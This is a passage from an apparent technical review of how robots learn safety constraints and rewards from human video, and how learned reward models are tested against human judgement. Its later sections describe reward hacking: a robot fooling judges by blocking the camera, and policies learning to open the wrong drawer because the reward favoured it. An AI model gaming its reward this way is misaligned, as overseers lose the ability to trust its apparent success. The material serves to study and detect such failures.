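Yang and Sibai use the result to build a safety filter, which changes a robot's commands only when they would lead to an unsafe state. The theory fits their filter because the filter runs on the same simulated system that produced the demonstrations, a condition that human video never meets. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning one region from each of several systems that move differently and keeping only the part that all the regions share, which should be close to the true failure set. They have not yet tested this. A household version might use video of people at the same desk with full cups and with empty ones, since people can stop an empty cup sooner.

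### Learning caution from seven videos

Scobee and Sastry treated all constraints as equally likely before seeing any demonstrations. In the cup example, this favours an explanation that forbids too much. The three candidates are that nothing is forbidden, that only the path over the laptop is, and that both that path and the back are. If they start out equally likely, the last has a posterior probability of 54%. Common sense suggests that the last candidate is very unlikely before any demonstrations. With prior probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, the posterior is 84% for the laptop rule alone and 2% for both rules. A sensible prior can therefore replace a stopping rule, and a language model is one place to get such a prior.

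*Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne et al., 2025) combines a prior of this kind with evidence from human video. The team used a colour and depth camera to record seven videos, each 30 seconds to 2 minutes long, of a person carrying one object past another on a table. They told the person only to move the object in a natural, safe way.

The system learns from the videos in three steps:

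1. Track both objects and measure the distance between them in every frame. The object to avoid is the one on the straight line between where the person picked something up and where they put it down.
2. Work out, for each pair of objects, what share of the frames had them closer than any given distance.
3. Train a small network to predict this curve from the appearance of the two objects, so that it also gives an answer for similar objects.

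For the prior, the team had ChatGPT list 338 kinds of household object and rate about 60,000 pairs from 1 (unsafe together) to 5 (safe), with a reason such as spillage or electrocution. The two parts are then multiplied:

viability = P(closer than *d* | safe, pair) × P(safe | pair)

The first factor comes from the videos and the second, the prior, from the language model. Low viability means high risk. Suppose a cup and a laptop are less than 20 cm apart in 10% of frames, and a cereal box and a laptop are that close in 60%. If the priors are 0.2 for the cup and 0.9 for the cereal box, the viability at 20 cm is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for the cup and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for the cereal box. In practice, Chen and colleagues raise the prior as distance grows, because otherwise a prior of zero would make two objects unsafe together even across a room from each other.

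An engineer wants the probability that a pair of objects is safe given that they are closer than *d*. By Bayes' rule, this equals the product above divided by P(closer than *d* | pair), which is how often the two objects come that close in safe and unsafe handling combined. Safe videos supply only part of that information. The team would also need to know how close people bring cups to laptops when they are being dangerous, which nobody recorded.

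Chen and colleagues leave the prior out. They assume that it is the same for every pair of objects, so dropping it doesn't change which pair looks riskier at a given distance. They argue that a robot could in principle move anything anywhere, and that objects cluster in real homes because of tasks or safety. But the videos also show people doing tasks. A person pouring tea has to bring the cup close to the kettle, while a person carrying the cup past a picture frame has no reason to go near the frame. Judged by distance alone, the picture frame could look more dangerous than the boiling water, and only the prior would correct the mistake.

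The team compared the system with human judgement in two ways. In the first, 17 people watched five videos of a cup moving to different places in each of two scenes, and ranked them by risk. The system agreed with them about the safest and riskiest video in both scenes. The best VLM setting, a version of ChatGPT that reasons before it answers, agreed in 9 of 12 queries. This is weak evidence that the system is better, because there were only four choices and the VLMs saw two frames of each video while the system saw twenty.

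In the second comparison, a robot carried objects past other objects in 16 experiments, and 14 people ranked the paths by risk. One method was a conventional planner that used the risk estimates to decide how much space to leave. The others were a VLA and another learned policy, both trained on about 30 careful demonstrations, and a person steering the robot.

| Who chose the path | Ranked safest (of 224) | Ranked in the safest two (of 224) |
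|---|---|---|
| Planner with risk estimates | 134 | 196 |
| Person steering the robot | 62 | 191 |
| VLA | 13 | 31 |
| Other learned policy | 14 | 29 |

Estimating risk explicitly clearly worked better here than relying on a policy to learn caution from a few demonstrations. People also ranked the planner safest about twice as often as they did the human operator, so it may have kept more distance than a person would think necessary. The extra distance does little harm on an open table but could leave a robot stuck on a crowded one.

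Both comparisons tested only the product of the two factors, so they don't show how much the seven videos added to the language model's prior about cups and laptops. But Chen and colleagues say the product matches human judgement better than either factor alone. They also describe the prior as the main reason the system can handle unfamiliar objects, and the videos as a way to adjust that prior for the objects in a particular task.

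### Safety that doesn't come from the video

*SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) lets a robot learn a task from a single video of a person without inferring any constraints from them. It identifies what changed in the room at each step and how the person moved. The robot then looks for its own way to produce the same changes, trying actions similar to the person's. Before each action, a set of networks estimates the chance that it will lead to a failure, and the robot takes the safest option. If no option looks safe, the robot reverses its last action and tries something else, and eventually goes back to try a different grasp.

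The networks learned about failures in simulation, where a robot can collide with a fridge without causing real damage. The researchers listed the types of failure in advance: collisions of the arm or the base, joints reaching their limits, excessive force, a lost grip and a dropped object.

The robot attempted seven household tasks, such as filling a pot and putting food in an oven, five times each. It completed each task at least twice, but never completed any when it copied the person's movements directly. A human observer judged 0.6% of its actions unsafe, compared with 14.2% when it explored without the networks. The robot needs about 15 minutes of practice for each step that involves handling something.

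Nearly every robot should avoid the listed failures in nearly every task. Carrying a full cup over a laptop isn't on the list, because the arm doesn't hit or drop anything. Bahety and colleagues mention the short list as a limitation. An engineer could add "liquid above electronics" to the simulation, but would first have to think of it, and the robot still wouldn't be inferring it from the video of a person going around the laptop.

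The two approaches complement each other. Simulation can teach a robot what its own body can't do safely, which human video can't show. Video and language can teach it what people in a home care about, which a generic simulation leaves out.

### Constraints that leave no trace in movement

Many household rules are about which objects to use rather than how to move. Someone reaches past a flatmate's mug and takes one from the back of the cupboard. Someone else wipes the table with the blue cloth because the green one is for the floor. Both people pass up an easier option, so constraint inference could learn that the first mug and the green cloth are off limits. But it wouldn't learn why, and the robot needs the reason to know what else the rule covers and when it stops applying. A rule about ownership also covers the flatmate's cheese, and stops applying if the flatmate says "help yourself".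 A rule about hygiene stops applying once the green cloth has been washed.

Constraints on noise are even harder to infer. A person who waits until the baby is awake before using the blender gives up time, but the wait is rarely recorded. The recording usually shows only someone using a blender, so a robot could easily conclude that using one is always fine. Closing a door slowly is visible in the person's movement, but it looks the same whether they are trying not to wake the baby or protecting a loose hinge.

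The state of a room can be evidence of choices that nobody filmed. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) gives the example of an intact vase standing where people walk. If the people who live there didn't care about the vase, it would probably be broken by now, so a robot can infer that they have been walking around it. The method considers what people might have done before the robot arrived and favours the rewards that would have led them to leave the room as it is now. Shah and colleagues tested it only in small simulated worlds. The same reasoning could apply to two cloths on separate hooks or a name written on a milk carton. The inference depends on knowing how long people have been in the room, since a vase put there this morning could be intact even if nobody cares about it.

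Other researchers test models on such rules directly. In *EgoNormia*, a benchmark from 2025, a VLM watches a first-person video and chooses the most appropriate next action and the reason for it. The questions cover safety, privacy, politeness, personal space and other norms. The best models at the time answered about half the questions correctly, while people answered more than 90% correctly. Models have improved a lot since, so those scores are a poor guide to current ones. Asking for the reason remains useful, because a model that picks the right action for the wrong reason is likely to apply the rule in the wrong cases. But a multiple-choice question also signals that a norm is relevant, and a robot in a kitchen has to recognize that without being prompted.

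The table shows what video can contribute to several kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | What the person visibly gives up | What has to come from language or prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Carry water around a laptop | A shorter path | Whether a cup with a lid is an exception |
| Leave a flatmate's mug alone | A nearer mug | Who owns what, and who has permission |
| Keep the floor cloth off the table | A nearer cloth | What each cloth touched before the recording |
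| Don't use the blender while the baby sleeps | Usually nothing that anyone records | That someone is asleep nearby |
| Never mix bleach with ammonia | Nothing, because no chore calls for it | The whole rule |

Video is most useful for learning rules that people are often tempted to break but visibly follow. It is least useful for dangers so obvious or so rare that nobody comes near them, including some of the worst. For those dangers, a robot needs a written rule or a model that already accounts for them.

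Video can also correct a prior that is too strict. A language model may predict that people take their shoes off indoors, and a week of footage will show whether this household does. A single clear exception could mean that the rule isn't absolute or that someone broke it by mistake. The robot can't tell which from the footage, but it can ask in a few seconds.

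## Checking a learned reward against what people judge

A learned reward can give a high score to a side effect or leave out a constraint without anyone noticing until a robot acts on it. To find such mistakes earlier, engineers ask people to judge recordings of robots at work, then compare those judgements with the reward's scores. Most of these comparisons have tested general reward models, which can score many tasks from a video and a written instruction.

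General reward models learn mostly from video of robots rather than people. Their faults still matter to anyone learning a reward from human video, because both kinds of reward learn from similar labels and few examples of failure.

### How three general reward models learn

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate how much of a task is done, given the instruction and the frames so far. For frame *t* of a recording with *T* frames, the label is *t*/*T*. If the recording is paired with an instruction from a different recording, every frame is labeled 0. They trained the network on about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot demonstrations, plus about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks, recorded where the robot would work.

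The team assumed that all these demonstrations were successful, so they made artificial failures by rewinding video. Suppose a ten-frame clip shows a robot picking up a cup. Playing frames 1 to 6 and then frames 5, 4 and 3 produces a clip in which the robot seems to grasp the cup and then lose it. The labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6, then fall to 0.3. The network receives a position marker for the first frame only, because a marker on every frame would let it predict *t*/*T* without using the pictures.

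*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives a whole recording one grade from 1 to 5. A 3 means the robot made good progress but violated a major requirement, and a 5 means the final state satisfies every requirement. The 45,072 training examples come from Open X-Embodiment and from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites test robot policies and score the results.

Lee and colleagues created examples of failure by cutting successful videos short and by using language models to write new instructions for the same video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a partial success if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and as a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot.

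Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) is a model with three outputs: a progress score for each frame, an estimate of whether the task is complete, and a judgement of which of two videos shows the task done better. Its progress labels for successful runs are again *t*/*T*. The comparisons let it learn from failed runs that have no progress labels, because the team can pair each one with a success at the same task and train the model to rank the success higher. Of its 1,059,370 training clips, 3.5% show only people, and another 3.4% come from collections that pair people with robots.

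### Faults that carry over to human video

A model trained on very few failed attempts may not learn to score failures low. This problem affects rewards from human video at least as much, since people filmed at home mostly succeed. An engineer could rewind, cut or relabel human video in the same ways, but Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that each method teaches something narrower than what failure looks like. A rewound video of someone lifting a cup looks more like someone putting it down than dropping it. Cutting a video short teaches the model to give unfinished work a partial score. Relabelling a video with a new instruction teaches the model to tell tasks apart, but not to detect when the robot did the right task with the wrong bowl.

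VIP, Rank2Reward and TimeRewarder also use elapsed time as a label for progress, because they learn from the timing or order of frames in successful videos. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues found that people operating robots often kept recording well after finishing the task. They watched ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended, usually 80% to 95% of the way through. These labels may be even less reliable for household video. The end times and descriptions in Epic Kitchens, the source of all their human-only clips, were so unreliable that they used the clips only for comparisons. In early experiments, training on Epic Kitchens alone still helped the model to score robots, whereas training on EgoDex, another collection of first-person video, did not. The team suggests that the varied, cluttered backgrounds in Epic Kitchens made the difference.

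The tests described below don't include VIP or the other rewards learned from human video, so the claim that those rewards share the faults is inferred from their labels and data rather than measured.

### How often models agree with people

RoboArena provides human judgements of real robot runs. An evaluator, who doesn't know which policy is which, writes an instruction and has several policies attempt it from similar starting positions. The evaluator then scores each attempt from 0 to 100, compares two of the attempts and writes a short reason for preferring one.

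Tian and colleagues used these scores to test ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL, which prompts a VLM (here GPT-5) to score the frames. For each run, they added up the model's frame scores. They then took pairs of runs at the same task and counted how often the model's totals put them in the same order as the evaluator had. Random guessing would match the evaluator on half the pairs.

| Task | Pairs in the same order as the human ranking |
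|---|---|
| Pick up an object and place it | 72% to 77% |
| Turn an object to a new position, or pour | low to mid 60s |
| Use a tool, such as wiping a whiteboard | 52% to 62% |

Even on the easiest tasks, the models got about one pair in four wrong, and on tasks with tools they did little better than guessing. The test may make them look somewhat worse than they are. People disagree about close pairs, so no model could match every evaluator, and adding up frame scores can favour long runs. For example, if two runs rise steadily from 0 to 1, one over 40 frames and the other over 20, the slower one gets about twice the total for the same result.

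Two videos show errors that these features can't explain. In the lid-and-bowl video described earlier, the predicted rewards kept rising even during the collision. In the other video, the robot was told to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising even though some of the nuts landed outside the plate. In both videos, the robot's movements resembled those of a successful run.

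One possible explanation is that cameras miss things that matter, such as force and touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these runs without feeling the forces either. Their reply is convincing for the lid and the nuts, because both mistakes are visible on video, but less convincing for the RoboArena scores if the evaluators had a better view of the robot than its cameras did.

### What real failures add

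Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure before it scored each run. Written descriptions, such as "the robot grasps the object but fails to release it", made little difference. Adding pictures from real failed runs improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks like picking and pushing, where failures are usually obvious.

For pouring and tool use, the model also needed example scores showing when the reward should fall and by how much. No such scores existed, so the team had GVL score pairs of runs ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the pair the same way the human evaluator had. Accuracy on these harder tasks then rose by about 10%. The example failures came from the same task the model was about to judge, so the gain may be smaller for tasks with no recorded failures.

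Failures are also useful as training data. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues measured how well versions of Robometer ranked failed, partly successful and successful runs in new scenes, on a scale where 1 is the correct order and 0 is no relationship. The version trained only on progress labels scored 0.31. Adding comparisons between videos, without any real failures, raised the score to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64.

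Made-up failures may be most valuable for the variety they add. Removing them from RoboReward's training data increased its average error from 0.85 to 1.45 grades on its full benchmark, but left the error on RoboArena runs almost unchanged at 0.8. RoboArena's real failures were enough for the one type of robot RoboArena uses, but not for other robots and scenes.

### Why a clock gets a perfect score

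Researchers usually evaluate progress scores with value-order correlation (VOC), the frame-order measure that GVL's developers used. VOC is the correlation between the model's score for each frame of a successful video and that frame's time, so a VOC of 1 means that the scores rise throughout the video.

Liang, Lin and colleagues tested a control that ignores the video and gives frame *t* of *T* a score of *t*/*T*. Its VOC is exactly 1 because the measure is comparing time with itself. The control's final score is the same for every run, so it can't be used to distinguish success from failure, and its score never falls, even after a setback. Neither fault lowers the VOC because engineers normally calculate it only on successful runs, in which progress increases with time.

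VOC can also hide real improvements. In the Robometer experiment, adding comparisons and failure data doubled the ranking score but raised VOC only from 0.93 to 0.94.

### Four ways to separate success from its appearance

To test what VOC misses, Liang, Lin and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K from 1,117 videos of robots attempting 52 real tasks under the control of learned policies. Annotators marked when each part of a task succeeded, failed or came undone, and software turned these marks into a score that falls when a result is lost. The benchmark has four groups of contrasting cases:

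- **Motion without effect.** A robot sweeps a rag across a table and the stain remains, or presses a switch that doesn't flip. A run that achieves the effect should score higher.
- **A broken constraint.** A robot picks up the right product and neatly puts it in the wrong basket. A run that uses the right basket should score higher.
- **A result that is later lost.** A robot shelves some books and then knocks the shelf over. The score should fall with the shelf.
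- **A hidden view.** A robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer, but the camera on its wrist shows only the drawer's front. The model should report that it can't tell, or at least become less certain.

The team tested 27 models, of which 19 were specialised reward models, seven were general-purpose VLMs and one chose between fixed answers. The table gives results for some of them, each using one camera at a time. The ranking column uses the same scale as the Robometer experiment. The last column combines the share of real setbacks that a model detected with the share of its detections that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

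| Model | VOC | Ranking whole runs | Noticing setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the whole video | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The best models judge whole runs well. In 28 tasks where some runs got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete run 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Among the tenth of all runs that Robometer scored highest, every run was a complete success, compared with 93% for RoboReward and 47% for a random selection.

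Some models gave failed runs high scores much more often than others did. The team measured the share of failed runs from the first two groups that scored at least as high as a typical success at the same task. It was 3% for Flora-Rewarder and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B.

No model reliably detected when a task went backwards. The team compared moments one second apart and found 1,702 falls in the true score, mostly because an attempt had failed or the robot had dropped something. GPT-6.1 Sol detected only 24% of these falls, though most of the falls it flagged were real. The smaller version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 detected 52%, but only 16% of the falls it flagged were real. It flagged a fall about a third of the time, so random guessing at that rate would have detected about a third of them.

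RoboReward caught 4%, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes. It can still filter recordings well, because filtering uses only the final score.

**Wrong placements.** Wrong placements were harder to detect than drops. Fifty-four of the setbacks followed a wrong placement, and the general-purpose VLMs detected these hardly more often than setbacks in general. Specialised models did better, especially Robometer and the smaller version of VLAC, but none detected more than half. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full progress when a robot released a product into the wrong basket. Unlike a drop, which looks like a setback under any instruction, a wrong placement looks like success unless the model checks the destination against the instruction.

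In 22 videos, the camera showed nothing of the task, yet six of the seven VLMs reported progress at 55% to 99% of the moments tested when comparing one pair of images at a time. No model answered that it couldn't tell, partly because the benchmark's prompt required a choice between progress and a setback even when the images were ambiguous. The result doesn't show how the models would answer if the prompt allowed "can't tell", which would be easy to test.

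More cameras can also help. Five specialised models that accept several views did better with a poor view plus two others than with one good view alone.

### Choosing a test for each use

An engineer should test a reward on the robot that will use it, with examples of all four problems. For the spilled water beside the laptop, the robot could wipe beside the puddle in one run, dry the table but carry the wet cloth over the laptop in a second, and dry the table but then knock over another glass in a third. In a fourth, the laptop's screen could hide the puddle from the camera. Each of the first three runs needs a matching run without the problem, and the fourth needs a second camera with a clear view.

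At least two people should judge the runs separately, without seeing the model's scores. If they often disagree, the model's scores can't be expected to match both sets of judgments. The test should also use the same cameras, frame rate and prompt as the finished system. In RRM-Bench-1K, giving a VLM pairs of images instead of the whole video changed its overall score for detecting progress and setbacks by as much as 0.17 on a 0-to-1 scale.

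| Use of the score | What to test | Controls | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering data | Whether the runs with the highest final scores are those that people judged successful | A random choice; the clock | The chosen runs are no better than a random choice |
| Stopping a robot | How many setbacks the model reports, how soon, and how often it reports one during a good run | Random alarms at the same rate; a score that always rises; a covered camera | It does no better than random alarms, or reports progress with the camera covered |
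| Training a policy | All four contrasts, then a short training run that people check | The clock; the same training with rewards from a person | One kind of bad run repeatedly scores as well as a good one |

**Filtering data** is the least demanding use, because the model only has to put finished runs in roughly the right order. Some models fail even at this. Of the tenth of runs that VLAC-8B scored highest, 40% were complete successes, compared with 47% of a random selection. A good model can help a lot. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer to pick useful segments from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot. On two tasks, policies trained on those segments succeeded 4.5 times as often, on average, as policies trained on the best alternative selection.

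**Stopping a robot** requires the model to detect trouble while the robot is still moving. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of images, it wrongly reported a setback at 8% of the moments when the task was advancing. Over 30 seconds of steady progress, that would be two or three false alarms. Waiting for several reports in a row would reduce false alarms but make the robot stop later.

Deciding whether a run has failed at all is easier. On 100 runs of seven tasks, Robometer scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed failures and false alarms, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward. A system that calls a person only after a run has failed could use such a model, but that system would not stop the cloth before it reached the laptop.

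**Training a policy** is the most demanding use because training favours whatever behaviour scores highest, even when the score is mistaken. A bad run that is rare in the test videos can become common once the robot learns that it scores well. Liang, Lin and colleagues report that tests on another benchmark, CriticHack, showed that training against a fixed reward can increase both successes and wrong-object failures, in which the robot competently handles something nobody asked for. A high average score is therefore not enough to justify training, and one repeatable way to get a high score for bad behaviour is a good reason not to start. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that none of the models they tested is ready to reward a policy moment by moment.

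Rewarding the robot only at the end of each run asks less of the model, since it doesn't have to notice every setback along the way. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate final grades led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They also trained a real robot with three different sources of reward and tested each resulting policy 20 times per task:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
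|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The policy trained on a person's rewards is the most useful control here, because it shows how much the robot could have learned from correct rewards. With RoboReward, the robot fell short of this control by 25 percentage points on the first task and 10 on the second, although 20 trials are too few to measure either gap precisely.

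## What happens when a robot is trained to maximise a learned reward

A robot trained to maximise a reward model's scores can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, including ones too rare to affect results on a fixed test set. Researchers call this reward hacking.

A robot can earn reward without doing the task even when people do the scoring. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, fitted reward functions to people's comparisons of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to fool the judges by placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth. These judges knew what a grasp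 was and only needed a better view, but a reward model can go wrong even when the view is clear.

### Rewards that rise without success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) asked a VLM whether a simulated robot had completed its task and used the answer as the only reward. On a nut-assembly task, the reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. The VLM often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object. On a can-moving task, it reported success for 26.1% of the clips in which the robot had not finished.

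To reduce these errors, the team gave a second VLM examples of the first VLM's mistakes and had it rewrite the task instruction. The software kept a new wording only if it worked better on three correctly labelled demonstrations. The new instructions described what to look for, such as a mug being fully under a coffee machine. On the can demonstrations, false reports of success fell to zero, but the share of real successes the VLM missed rose from zero to 31%. The team made this trade deliberately, because a robot trained to maximise reward learns to do whatever earns a false one. When a real robot arm learned to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher with the new instruction than with the old one, and about the same as with a hand-written test of success.

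Progress scores can also reward a robot for stopping short. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which introduced one of the reward models that Tian and colleagues tested, proves this for a reward equal to the rise in progress at each step, Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), when each later step's reward is discounted by a further factor of γ. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot's first step takes its progress from 0 to 0.9. If it stops there, its total reward is 0.9. To finish, it has to regrasp the object, which lowers its progress to 0.2 on the second step, where it stays until it reaches 1 on the fifth. The total is then 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.9⁴ × 0.8, or about 0.80, so stopping gives the higher total. Potential shaping avoids this by multiplying Φ(*s′*) by γ, so that the choice between the two plans depends on a separate reward for finishing.

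In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used Robo-Dopamine's scores to train a simulated arm to close a microwave. They saved the policy at regular intervals, and the 20% of saved versions that earned the most reward closed the microwave in only 0.5% of tests. With the team's own reward, which compares the robot's latest movement with one predicted from successful human and robot videos, the figure was 100%. However, the team gave the robot its Robo-Dopamine progress score as reward at every step, so it could earn reward by waiting in any state that scored well. Part of the failure may therefore come from how the team used the scores.

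*ConRFT* (2025) warns that a robot might also exploit a success detector trained for a single task, by learning to hold its gripper wherever the detector gives a false positive. An engineer who measures real success would notice all of these failures, because success stays low while the reward rises.

### When success and failure rise together

Measuring success isn't always enough. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. These labels came from the simulator's record of object positions, which the reward models didn't receive.

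The starting policy, trained by imitation, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then gave it 5,040 practice attempts, with Robometer's estimate of the probability of success as the reward at the end of each attempt. For comparison, the team ran the same training with the simulator's true measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. They tested all the policies from the same 512 starting conditions.

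| Reward used in training | Runs | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, used as its developers recommend | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True measure from the simulator | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both rates rose in all five Robometer runs. With the true measure, the change in wrong-object failures was too small to distinguish from zero.

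Robometer's developers, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, had already found this fault in RoboReward. When they trained a real robot with each model, RoboReward often gave its top score for picking up the wrong object. Training raised the robot's success rate from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. Robometer evidently makes the same mistake on only some tasks.

Luo and colleagues also ran their drawer policies on a real arm with a matching cabinet, without further training, for 120 trials per condition. The starting policy succeeded in 10.8% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 8.3%. The policies trained with Robometer succeeded in 17.5% and opened the wrong drawer in 24.2%, while those trained with the true measure succeeded in 20.0% and opened the wrong drawer in 10.0%. There were too few trials to be sure that Robometer training had raised the success rate. Success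 rates alone would have suggested an improvement, even though the robot now opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one.

### Why both outcomes grow

Suppose that training looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, the best policy is

π(attempt) ∝ π₀(attempt) × exp(*r* / β)

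where π₀(attempt) is the probability that the starting policy would make this attempt and *r* is the attempt's reward. Training therefore reweights what the robot already does. A small β means a weak penalty and strong optimisation, the reverse of β's effect on the size of the penalty.

The table shows an illustrative case with β = 0.5. The starting shares come from the drawer policy. The scores are round numbers similar to Robometer's real averages, which were 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures.

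| Outcome | Starting share | Score | Share × exp(score / 0.5) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.7 | 0.70 | 30% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.7 | 0.57 | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.2 | 1.02 | 45% |

Both kinds of competent behaviour become more common, and attempts that achieved nothing become rarer. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the average for all attempts, which is 0.36 here. Opening the wrong drawer can therefore become more common without scoring higher than opening the right one. If it scored 0.2 like the other failures, its share would fall to 11% and success would rise to 36%.

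Stronger optimisation can lower the success rate. Suppose the wrong drawer scores 0.8 instead of 0.7. At β = 0.5, success and wrong-object failures both reach 29%. At β = 0.05, wrong-object failures make up 86% of attempts and success drops to 14%, below where it started. Luo and colleagues saw this pattern when they froze the policy, which turns random numbers into movements, and trained only the choice among 24 fixed sets of those numbers. In one such run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

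The formula only approximates the training of a whole policy, which can also learn movements the robot never made before. Its predictions were still fairly close. When the team reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts to match the reward gained in training, the formula predicted rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The average rises over eight training runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

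In a second set of runs, which began from a different starting policy, most of the new successes and wrong-object failures came from attempts that had failed in other ways. Across five Robometer runs, 302 of these attempts became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Switches between success and the wrong drawer nearly cancelled out, with 45 in one direction and 50 in the other.

### Why the usual checks pass

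Engineers commonly check whether a reward model separates successes from failures. One measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850 overall, but only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

The problem is hard to see in the overall figure because only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer. Robometer scored 0.539 against those and 0.914 against the other 352, which gives a weighted average of 0.850. A model that matched Robometer on the other 352 but ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success would still have scored 0.76.

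The other common check is whether success rises during training, and it did. Lee and colleagues found that more accurate rewards led to more successful policies, and concluded that accuracy on held-out recordings is a good guide to a reward's usefulness. But they compared accuracy only with success rates, so their conclusion may hold for success without covering what else the policy learns.

Luo and colleagues traced the fault by rescoring the same recordings with different instructions. With the instruction "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell almost to zero, so it does use the instruction. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer scored 0.75 on average, while those that opened the top drawer scored 0.60. Robometer could recognise that a drawer was being opened, but not whether it was the one in the instruction. RoboReward-8B had the same problem. They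 recommend training reward models on examples of the right action applied to the wrong object.

The policy learned to open the wrong drawer more often because the learned reward favoured it, not because the policy generalised badly. The policies trained with the true measure had the same starting point, cabinet and training algorithm, but didn't learn to do so. The test also didn't put the robot in an unfamiliar scene, as a test for goal misgeneralisation would.

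### Predicting the problem before training

The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so Luo and colleagues could test it by making predictions before training. Their second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Stacking the decoy therefore took the place of stacking the red cube, so the relevant comparison was between the scores for stacking each cube.

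Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target cube, position affected the score more than which cube the robot had used. The team predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in one of three placements.

| Placement | Average score, wrong cube | Average score, right cube | Prediction for wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after training |
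|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right cube first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Right cube second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Right cube first, near-red or blue decoy | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the last two placements, success rose to 88% and 84%, so the same flawed reward model worked well when its bias happened to favour the correct cube. Testing only one of those placements would not have revealed the flaw.

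Luo and colleagues turned the method into a check that an engineer can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy, for 120 to 512 attempts in their studies.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace. On the drawer task, that means all attempts. On the stacking task, it means the correct stacks.

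The check predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. On a real robot, a person can do the labelling from video. The check would have worked there too, since Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59 on the real drawer videos, compared with 0.10 for all attempts.

The fourth step takes some judgement. In the second stacking placement, wrong stacks scored above the 0.34 average for all attempts, so comparing them with that average would have raised a false alarm. The check also covers only failures that someone has labelled and that the starting policy already produces. It could not have flagged the robot hand blocking the camera unless the hand had sometimes done so before training.

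### Putting the other objects back

Optimising more gently doesn't solve the problem, because wrong-object failures had already begun to rise by the earliest measurement. A separate success detector raised success by 15.8 points from the second starting policy without increasing wrong-object failures, but training it required 384 labelled attempts for that one task.

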